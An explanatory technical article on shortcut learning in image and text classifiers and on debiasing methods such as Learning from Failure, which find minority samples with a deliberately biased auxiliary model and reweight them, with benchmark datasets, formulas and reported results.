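# Debiasing models trained on biased data by finding and reweighting minority samples

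## What it means for training data to be biased

A classifier is a program that learns from examples with known answers to sort inputs into classes. Its training data is biased when a property of the inputs that has nothing to do with the task still predicts the right answer almost every time. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo collection where only boats appear on water. A network trained on that collection can label every boat in it correctly by detecting water, but it will probably misclassify a boat in a dry dock. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. Debiasing means training a model to do the intended task even though the data contains a shortcut. One family of debiasing methods looks for the few training examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer and gives them more influence.

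### Colored MNIST and the basic vocabulary

The usual toy example is Colored MNIST, a biased version of MNIST. The original dataset has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all in grayscale. To make the biased version, Nam and colleagues chose ten colours at random, paired each digit with one, and dyed most images of a digit in slightly varying shades of its colour. They gave each remaining image the colour of one of the other nine digits. The task is still to identify the digit, but on the training images, using colour alone would work almost as well as reading the digit.

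Colour is the *bias attribute*, the input property that the shortcut relies on. Suppose most zeros are red. A red zero is then a *bias-aligned* sample, because a rule that uses only colour classifies it correctly. A green zero is a *bias-conflicting* sample, or minority sample, because the same rule misclassifies it. The *bias ratio*, written ρ, is the share of training samples that are bias-aligned. The published versions of Colored MNIST have ratios of 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%. Of the 60,000 training images, about 1,200 are bias-conflicting at 98% and about 300 at 99.5%.

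A *group* is the set of all samples that share one label and one value of the bias attribute. Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, so it has 100 groups. When 98% of the images are aligned, the ten aligned groups hold roughly 5,880 images each. The ninety conflicting groups, such as green zeros, hold about 13 each, so a model has very few examples of each to learn from.

Nam and colleagues also formally define a biased dataset using two conditions. First, the bias attribute $a_b$ must leave almost no doubt about the label $y$. They write this as $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, where the conditional entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty about $y$ that remains once $a_b$ is known. Second, there must be a decision rule that identifies $a_b$ correctly and that the designer did not intend. On Colored MNIST at 98%, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.2 bits, compared with 3.3 bits when neither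 colour nor shape is known. Even when a dataset meets both conditions, whether a network takes the shortcut also depends on whether the shortcut is easier to learn than the task.

"Aligned" and "conflicting" describe a sample relative to one particular shortcut, so in a dataset with two shortcuts, a sample can be aligned with one and conflict with the other. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant of MNIST called Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour matches it in 95%. If the two colours vary independently, only about one image in 2,000 conflicts with both.

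In real photographs, whether a picture is a minority sample can depend on which cue the model uses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) describes a collection in which cats, dogs and people mostly appear together, and a model that has to detect cats. A picture of a cat and a dog without people deserves extra weight if the model relies on people as its cue, but if the model relies on dogs, the extra weight makes the problem worse.

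### What standard training minimises

A network that classifies digits ends in ten numbers, one per class, known as *logits*. Write $f(x)$ for the list of logits on input $x$, and $f(x)[k]$ for the one that belongs to class $k$. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(k \mid f(x)) = \frac{e^{f(x)[k]}}{\sum_{k'} e^{f(x)[k']}}$$

A logit of 3 for "zero" and of 0 for each of the other nine digits gives "zero" a probability of about 0.69. The *cross-entropy loss* on a sample with true label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label:

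$$\ell(f(x), y) = -\log p(y \mid f(x))$$

With the logits above, the loss is 0.37 if the image shows a zero and 3.37 if it shows any other digit. Most of the formulas for finding and weighting minority samples use $p(y \mid f(x))$.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss over all training samples, with every sample weighted equally. On Colored MNIST at a ratio of 98%, a model could ignore shape, give 98% probability to the digit paired with the image's colour, and split the other 2% evenly over the remaining nine digits. Its average loss would be about 0.14, compared with 2.30 for a model that guesses all ten digits equally, so using colour alone reduces the loss by about 94%. Each conflicting image would still have a loss of about 6.1, but because these images make up only 2% of the samples, they would add just 0.12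 to the average.

A network can push the average training loss below 0.14 either by learning what digits look like or by memorising the 1,200 exceptions one at a time. As Mucsányi and colleagues point out, nothing in ordinary training stops a model from relying on spurious cues alone, and a test set with the same correlation will not reveal that reliance.

### Three measures of accuracy

Papers on this subject report three kinds of accuracy, and mixing them up causes a fair amount of confusion. *Average accuracy* is accuracy on test data distributed like the training data. *Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on test data in which the bias attribute carries no information about the label. For Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues measure it on a test set with equally many images for every pairing of digit and colour. When the groups in a test set differ in size, they take the unweighted mean of the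 group accuracies. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

A dataset with four groups is enough to distinguish the three. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) constructed one such dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to classify the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report the accuracy of standard training on each group. They also report that waterbirds make up 23% of the training data, and the approximate group shares follow from these percentages. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical model that uses only the background.

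| | Share of training data | Standard training | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 73.3% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 72.6% | 0% |
| **Average accuracy** | | 97.3% | 95% |
| **Unbiased accuracy** | | 85.4% | 50% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 72.6% | 0% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so for standard training it is 0.73 × 99.3 + 0.22 × 96.3 + 0.04 × 73.3 + 0.01 × 72.6, or about 97.3%. Unbiased accuracy weights the four groups equally, which gives 85.4%. The trained network beats a model that ignores the bird by just over two percentage points on average accuracy and by more than seventy on the worst group.

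Results like those in the last column occur in practice. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on Waterbirds for one pass through the data, it reached 93.8% average accuracy but only 6.7% on its worst group. Anyone who checked only the average would have had little reason to worry. Average accuracy also tends to fall somewhat when a method removes the shortcut, so a paper that reports only unbiased or worst-group accuracy leaves out that drop.

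Unbiased accuracy can also mislead, because its scale depends on the number of classes. A pure shortcut rule gets 50% on Waterbirds, where two of the four groups are aligned, but only 10% on Colored MNIST, where ten of the hundred groups are. An unbiased test set for Colored MNIST consists of 90% conflicting images, so the unbiased score is close to the score on conflicting images alone. At a ratio of 98%, Nam and colleagues measured 62.3% and 58.1% for standard training. With two classes, easy aligned samples make up half of the score and can raise it well above the accuracy on conflicting samples. For recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, they measured 70.3% unbiased accuracy and 52.5% on the conflicting samples.

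### The other datasets

Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the design of Colored MNIST to photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images of ten kinds of object, and Nam and colleagues paired each kind with one way of degrading an image. The first version uses snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation. The second uses four types of noise and five types of blur, and leaves the tenth kind of object uncorrupted. The ratios are again 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%, so a ratio of 98% leaves about 1,000 conflicting images. Both versions are much harder than Colored MNIST, partly because severe corruption also damages the object that the model is supposed to recognise, whereas colouring a digit leaves it legible. At 98%, standard training reached an unbiased accuracy of 30.2% on the first version and 28.3% on the second.

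Waterbirds is also a composite. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto ocean, lake or forest backgrounds. The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. Because they controlled the pasting, they could split each kind of bird evenly between water and land backgrounds in the validation and test sets, which gives steadier estimates for the rare groups. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

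The other three common datasets contain unintentional correlations. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the bias attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images. MultiNLI is a language task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers often used negations when writing contradictions, so Sagawa and colleagues used the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence as the bias attribute. Their training set has 206,175 examples in six groups. The smallest group has 1,521 examples, in which the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first.

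Finally, in CivilComments-WILDS, the model labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Toxicity correlates with mentions of particular demographic identities, so a model may learn to treat a mention as a sign of toxicity. The dataset has eight identity categories, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ. Pairing each category with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

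Liu and colleagues ran standard training on the last four of these datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Bias attribute | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | Relation of two sentences | Negation word | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Toxicity | Identity mentioned | 92.6% | 57.4% |

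The terms "aligned" and "conflicting" describe the samples in Colored MNIST well but fit some other datasets poorly. In MultiNLI, a negation word points to contradiction, but the absence of one does not single out either of the other two labels. Rarity is a decent guide to where a shortcut does damage, but the smallest group is not always the one with the lowest accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, standard training did worst on neutral pairs with a negation (67.9%) and better on the smaller group of entailed pairs with a negation (80.4%).

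### Same name, different dataset

Zhao and colleagues introduced gradient alignment, a method that resets the sample weights at every training step, and tested it on "Biased Waterbirds" and "Biased CelebA", which are modified versions of the standard datasets. They balanced the number of images per class in both so that class imbalance would not be confused with bias. The bias ratios are 95% and 99%.

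For Waterbirds, this means that waterbirds make up half of the training data instead of 23%. The change is far larger for CelebA. In the standard version, nearly all blond people are women, but non-blond women are common. The four group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report fit their average of 95.6% only if about half of the non-blond faces are female, which would put the bias ratio of standard CelebA near 55%. In Biased CelebA the ratio is 99%, so non-blond women are rare, as blond men already were.

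The extended paper by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, also uses a different main measure. It mainly reports unbiased accuracy, which is the mean accuracy over the four groups, while most work on the standard versions reports worst-group accuracy, so comparing figures between the two is meaningless. Results on the same measure are not directly comparable either. For standard training on hair colour, the mean over the four groups is 82.7% when calculated from the group results of Liu and colleagues, 77.4% in the extended paper on Biased CelebA, and 70.3% in the experiments of Nam and colleagues. The three teams used different data, training schedules and rules for choosing the final model.

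Baseline results also differ between papers on datasets that were not renamed. On Colored MNIST at a ratio of 98%, Nam and colleagues got 62.3% accuracy from standard training, while Zhao and colleagues got 73.6% with the same small network. The second team trained for twice as long and reported the best epoch (pass through the data), which may account for some of the gap. On standard Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for standard training is 60.0% in one paper and 72.6% in another. It is therefore safest to judge any debiasing result by its gain over the baseline in the same table.

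### How much is known about the bias

Methods also differ in what somebody has to tell them, and Zhao and colleagues sort them by three settings.

In the easiest setting, every training sample comes with a label for the bias attribute, such as the color of a digit or the background behind a bird. Comparing these labels with the class labels identifies the conflicting samples, and the open question is how to weight them. Collecting the bias labels is the hard part. When Nam and colleagues built a dataset of human actions that correlate with places, such as climbing with rock walls, they had no labels for the places. Crowd workers had to answer a series of yes-or-no questions about each picture and draw a box around the clue, and the finished dataset has only 2,595 images.

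A somewhat less demanding approach requires a person to know the type of bias but not to label individual samples. The person can then design a model that can use little except the shortcut. For instance, if a system for recognising actions in video relies too much on scenery, a network that processes still frames will pick up the scenery and miss the motion, and its mistakes show where the scenery misleads. The approach depends on identifying the type of bias correctly. HEX, a method designed to remove reliance on texture, did not help on Colored MNIST when Nam and colleagues tried it at a ratio of 98%. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 17.8%, compared with 30.2% for standard training.

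Methods that detect minority samples are most useful in the hardest setting, where nobody has identified the bias. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the problem has no solution if every training sample is bias-aligned and no further information is available. If all zeros are red and all red digits are zeros, for example, nothing in the data shows that the task is about shape rather than colour. The training data must therefore include some samples that conflict with the bias, even if no one knows which they are. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and add that their method also relies on a yes-or-no human judgement that the bias in the dataset is of the kind a network learns before it learns the task.

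## Why networks learn the shortcut first

Methods that look for minority samples without bias labels assume that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the task, and that networks learn easier features earlier. Early in training, a network would then rely on the shortcut and have a high loss on bias-conflicting samples, so these methods treat a high early loss as a sign that a sample is bias-conflicting. Experiments on benchmark data support most of this reasoning. The last step is the weakest, because other kinds of sample also have high losses early in training.

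### Exchanging the task and the shortcut

In Colored MNIST, colour and digit predict each other, so either can be the label and the other the shortcut. To test whether ease of learning matters, Nam and colleagues trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. They did the same with the objects and corruptions in both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives the unbiased accuracy of each network and of a similar network trained on data without the correlation. The bias ratio was apparently 99%.

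| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Biased training | Unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Object | Corruption | 21.1% | 79.7% |
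| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Corruption | Object | 98.6% | 99.8% |

The digit classifier loses nearly half of its accuracy because of the colour shortcut. The colour classifier loses almost none, although the correlation in its training data is just as strong. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers unbiased accuracy compared with training on unbiased data, and *benign* if it does not. They argue that a bias is malignant only when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target.

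On its own, this explanation is close to circular, because the drop in accuracy is also the evidence for which attribute is easier. The last column provides a partial check. Without any correlation, networks scored higher on colours than on digits and much higher on corruptions than on objects. In all three datasets, the attribute with the higher score did the damage as a shortcut, and the damage was greater where the gap was wider. However, final accuracy does not measure speed of learning. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) note in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* that the field still needs a theoretical definition of "ease of learning".

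The loss curves give more direct evidence about the order of learning. When Nam and colleagues trained with a malignant bias, the loss on aligned samples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on conflicting samples first rose, and began to fall only once the aligned loss was near zero. This rise is expected as a network learns the colour rule, because the rule has a higher loss on conflicting images than guessing does. With a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

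In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on chest X-rays, swapping which attribute the network had to predict, the diagnosis or the source of the image. They took most of their pneumonia cases from one collection and most of their healthy cases from another, so that the source predicted the diagnosis about 90% of the time. A network trained to detect pneumonia soon learned to recognise the source, but one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the diagnosis.

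### Simplicity bias

One explanation for this preference is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, it needs four.

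One experiment used a dataset with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One feature separated the classes with a single threshold, while each of the other 49 needed a rule with four pieces. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some features' values across examples, breaking their link to the label. Shuffling all 49 complex features didn't change the predictions, but shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

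"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" reports the same pattern with images that stacked an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, even though one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to the debiasing problem, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature could predict it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. They scored 98% or higher on the training data, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covers them. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%, so they had enough capacity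 to do so. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it.

All of these datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple by their definition. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers have relied on semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply one and show that networks with one hidden layer have the bias.

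### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns, but not why it doesn't go on to learn the digit's shape once it knows the colour. *Gradient starvation* is one explanation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea into a general account of training with cross-entropy loss.

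Once a network trained on Colored MNIST has learned to use colour, it learns little about shape from nearly all of the images. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the logit of the correct class has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient for every image has a size of about 0.9. Once the network has learned to predict zero from red and gives a red zero a probability of 0.98, the gradient for that image drops to 0.02. The zero is still legible, but learning its shape would hardly reduce the loss on that image any further. When 98% of the images have the colour that matches their digit, this happens to 58,800 of the 60,000 images.

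Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

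For their general result they considered two classes and a very wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its parameters. In this approximation, each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$ in the training data, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that making feature $i$ stronger weakens the final response to feature $j$. They proved that when two features partly share the same examples, the stronger one starves the weaker one. This is not always harmful. If the dominant feature also holds in the test data, starvation may protect the network from overfitting to weaker ones.

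Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large logits. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and one logit $f(x_i)$ per sample, the network minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i f(x_i)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual alternative, a penalty on the network's weights, leaves the training dynamics of different samples coupled through the features that they share. In the linear approximation, the penalty on logits cancels this coupling, so a strong feature no longer holds back a weak one.

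One test of the penalty, spectral decoupling, used a two-class variant of Colored MNIST with 25% label noise. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test set and spectral decoupling 68.4%, while a network trained on grayscale images scored 73.0%. The penalised network had still learned the colour, because on blank images containing only colour, it and the standard network both scored 9.4%, close to the 10% expected from predicting by colour alone. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh it.

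On hair-colour classification in CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. That is a large gain for a method that does not identify minority samples. The gain depended on careful tuning, though. The CelebA version has four settings, two for each class. On Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings with access to the test environment, which they acknowledge is not generally available.

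### Recent theory on the order of learning

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network from the start to the end of training, without the linear approximation. Each input is a list of $d$ entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of samples.

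In this analysis, the weights on the shortcut and on the task both grow geometrically at first. The shortcut has a head start by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, and the network soon bases its predictions on it. The network then becomes confident on aligned samples, which shrinks their gradients, much as in gradient starvation. The shortcut's growth slows, but the task feature barely grows. Accuracy approaches 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the task without the shortcut.

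The full proof applies only when the share of conflicting samples shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. If that share stays constant, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it reaches about $\rho$, and the task feature has a chance to catch up. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the task feature then grows at a rate of

$$2\rho(1-\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

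The rate is about 0.15 at a bias ratio of 98% and 0.05 at 99.5%, so the task feature takes about three times as long to catch up at the higher ratio. In simulations with enough conflicting samples, some neurons learned the task while others kept the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu et al., 2024) had already reported this division in experiments. It also found that the periods in which a network learns the shortcut and the task cannot always be separated, which limits debiasing methods that exploit early learning.

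Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for the step from early learning to high loss. Let $\beta_s$ be the strength of the shortcut and $\beta_c$ the strength of the feature that the model should use. If

$$\beta_s(2\rho - 1) > \beta_c,$$

then for some period at the start of training the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every aligned sample and above $\log 2$ on every conflicting one. With two classes, $\log 2$ (about 0.69) is the loss of a coin flip. At a ratio of 98%, the shortcut has to be only about 4% stronger than the intended feature to meet the condition, but at 80% it has to be about 1.7 times as strong. The result again uses the linear approximation and does not specify how long the period lasts in practice. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a network on Waterbirds and tracked its logits for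 landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The logits for the background converged much faster than those for the bird.

The order of learning also depends on how one trains the network. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared the optimizers Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on synthetic data with a complex core feature and a simple shortcut. Networks trained with Adam used the core feature more and the shortcut less than those trained with SGD. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a Colored MNIST experiment in which neurons relied increasingly on the shortcut until a large gradient update, presumably caused by errors on conflicting samples, abruptly ended that growth. The gap in early loss may therefore differ substantially between training setups, even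 when the data is identical.

### When a high early loss misleads

Mislabelled samples are the most obvious false positives. Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves to earlier work in which networks learned randomly labelled samples late. If 1% of the labels in Colored MNIST were wrong at a bias ratio of 99.5%, about 600 images would be mislabelled, compared with about 300 genuine minority samples. A search for high early loss would then find roughly two errors for every useful image, and giving them all more weight would push the network to learn the errors. Changing the loss function may not help. Luo and colleagues find shortcuts with a loss that makes the network fit easy samples quickly, but that loss was originally designed to keep networks from fitting noisy labels.

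Difficult aligned samples are less of a problem as long as the shortcut dominates. A hard-to-recognise waterbird in front of an obvious lake has a low early loss because the model can classify the image from the lake. Fazla and Hashemi show that, because of the background, a common-looking bird in Waterbirds can get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one. But if the lake is hard to make out, an aligned image can also have a high loss. Groups can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports such differences in balanced data without any obvious shortcut, where a high loss would only indicate the harder group.

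If the shortcut is no easier than the task, early loss does not distinguish the two kinds of sample, but standard training also does little harm. Intermediate cases are harder to handle. Luo and colleagues built a training set in which gender predicted pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in 89% of the images. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Standard training scored 89.4% on aligned images and 77.2% on conflicting ones. When the shortcut was the source of the X-ray, at a similar ratio, the figures were 96.5% and 31.2%. Gender was evidently a much weaker shortcut, but it still left a gap of 12 points. Nam and colleagues' method, which is based on early loss, barely narrowed that gap, scoring 77.5% on the conflicting images.

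A low bias ratio can also make the approach counterproductive. On Colored MNIST with 20% conflicting images, Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured 94.9% unbiased accuracy for standard training, 85.2% for their own debiasing method and 70.2% for that of Nam and colleagues. With only 0.5% conflicting images, their method did better than standard training, at 71.6% against 43.7%. They conclude that at 20% the shortcut is probably no longer easier to learn than the task. That is possible, but colour is no harder to see in this version of the data. It may instead be that 12,000 conflicting images are enough for standard training to learn the digits, and that the debiasing methods do harm by giving the aligned images too little weight. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

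## Finding minority samples with a deliberately biased model

A gap in early loss is useful only if a method can turn it into sample weights before the network also learns the exceptions. Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one network to stay biased and uses its errors to weight the samples for another. A year later, Liu and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains an ordinary network briefly, collects the samples it gets wrong, and trains a new network with those samples repeated many times. Both remain common baselines, for example in *VB-Mitigator* (2025), an open-source framework for comparing debiasing methods on images.

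### How LfF amplifies a bias

LfF trains two networks on the same batches of data. At each step, it updates the auxiliary biased model, $f_B$, to strengthen what that model already predicts well. It also updates the debiased model, $f_D$, the one meant for use, weighting each sample based on the losses of both networks.

Ordinary cross-entropy is a poor choice for training $f_B$, because the samples with the worst predictions have the largest gradients and push the network to correct its mistakes. LfF uses *generalized cross-entropy* (GCE) instead:

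$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the sample's true label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the usual cross-entropy, $-\log p$. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which is proportional to the mean absolute error.

To see what GCE does in training, differentiate it with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$. The derivative of $-\log p$ is $-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta}$, so

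$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = -p^{q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = p^q \left(-\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta}\right) = p^q\, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

GCE is therefore cross-entropy with each sample's gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, the value that Nam and colleagues used, a sample with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and a sample with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. Under cross-entropy, the gradients at the correct logit are 0.1 for the well-predicted sample and 0.9 for the badly predicted one. Under GCE, they are about 0.09 and 0.18, so the badly predicted sample's gradient is about twice as large instead of nine times as large.

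The effect is much stronger once the network has learned the shortcut. On Colored MNIST with a bias ratio of 98%, the colour rule gives 98% probability to the digit paired with the colour and 0.2% to each of the others. Under cross-entropy, the many small gradients of the aligned images and the few large gradients of the conflicting images add up to nearly the same total. Becoming more confident about colour would therefore not reduce the loss, and the network can improve further only by learning shapes or memorising exceptions. Under GCE, each conflicting image keeps only 1.4% of its cross-entropy gradient. The total gradient of the aligned images is then about 70 times that of the conflicting ones, so the network becomes even more confident about colour.

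Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) introduced GCE in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* to stop networks from fitting mislabelled samples, which, like minority samples, tend to have a low $p$. They kept $q$ below 1 because at $q = 1$ GCE becomes the mean absolute error, which gives difficult samples so little weight that training is very slow. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object, a network trained with the mean absolute error never got above 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. LfF uses GCE's down-weighting of low-$p$ samples to find samples worth learning from.

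Nam and colleagues checked whether the amplification was necessary by training $f_B$ with ordinary cross-entropy and leaving the rest of LfF unchanged. On Colored MNIST at a ratio of 99%, the unbiased accuracy of the debiased model fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, slightly below the 50.3% of standard training. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.4% to 25.2%, compared with 22.7% for standard training. Their learning curves suggest that accuracy fell because $f_B$, when trained with cross-entropy, learned enough about shape to classify about half of the conflicting digits correctly, so its errors no longer distinguished those images. When trained with GCE, $f_B$ classified all of the aligned digits correctly and did little better than chance on the conflicting ones.

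### The relative-difficulty weight

The debiased model uses ordinary cross-entropy, but LfF multiplies the loss on each sample by a weight that compares the two networks:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

When training starts, both networks perform at chance level, so their losses are about equal and every weight is near 0.5. The weights then separate as $f_B$ learns the shortcut. The table shows an example in which the biased model has learned that zeros are usually red and the debiased model gives both images the same probability.

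| | Red zero (aligned) | Green zero (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "zero" from $f_B$ | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Loss of $f_B$ | 0.02 | 4.61 |
| Probability of "zero" from $f_D$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loss of $f_D$ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Weight $W$ | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The green zero has about 24 times the weight of the red one. If these weights were typical at a bias ratio of 98%, the aligned images would still hold about two-thirds of the total weight, because they far outnumber the conflicting ones.

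Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the weight, somewhat oddly, goes up as the debiased model gets better at a sample, but that multiplying by the loss offsets this because the loss goes down at the same time. The weighted loss is the product of the two losses divided by their sum, so it never exceeds the smaller of the two. For the red zero, it stays below 0.02 however badly the debiased model does on that image.

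Losses fluctuate from one step to the next, so Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each sample's loss. *EMO-Debias* (2025), which adapts LfF to recognising emotions in speech, keeps this averaging.

They also tried combining the two networks with the rule from RUBi, an earlier method for answering questions about images, which uses the biased model's output to mask the other network's predictions. With this rule in place of the weights, unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99.5% was 36.4%, about one point above standard training. Evidently, a good biased model was not enough on its own, and much of the improvement came from the reweighting.

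### What LfF achieved

The table gives unbiased accuracy for standard training and for LfF in the original experiments, averaged over three runs.

| Bias ratio | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first), standard | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first), LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second), standard | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second), LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
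| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 28.3% | 48.8% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 17.4% | 34.1% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF's accuracy gain grows from 8 points when 95% of training images fit the bias to 28 points when 99.5% do. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain stays between 14 and 21 points, but accuracy is still low when images that conflict with the bias are rare. LfF beat group DRO, which uses bias labels to minimize the worst group's loss, in eleven of the twelve settings.

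Results were more mixed on photographs with less artificial correlations. In CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, accuracy on conflicting samples rose from 52.5% to 81.2% for hair colour and from 33.8% to 45.5% for heavy makeup. The debiased model still misclassified more than half of the conflicting samples in the makeup task. On the dataset of actions and places, where the test images show each action in an unusual place, average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

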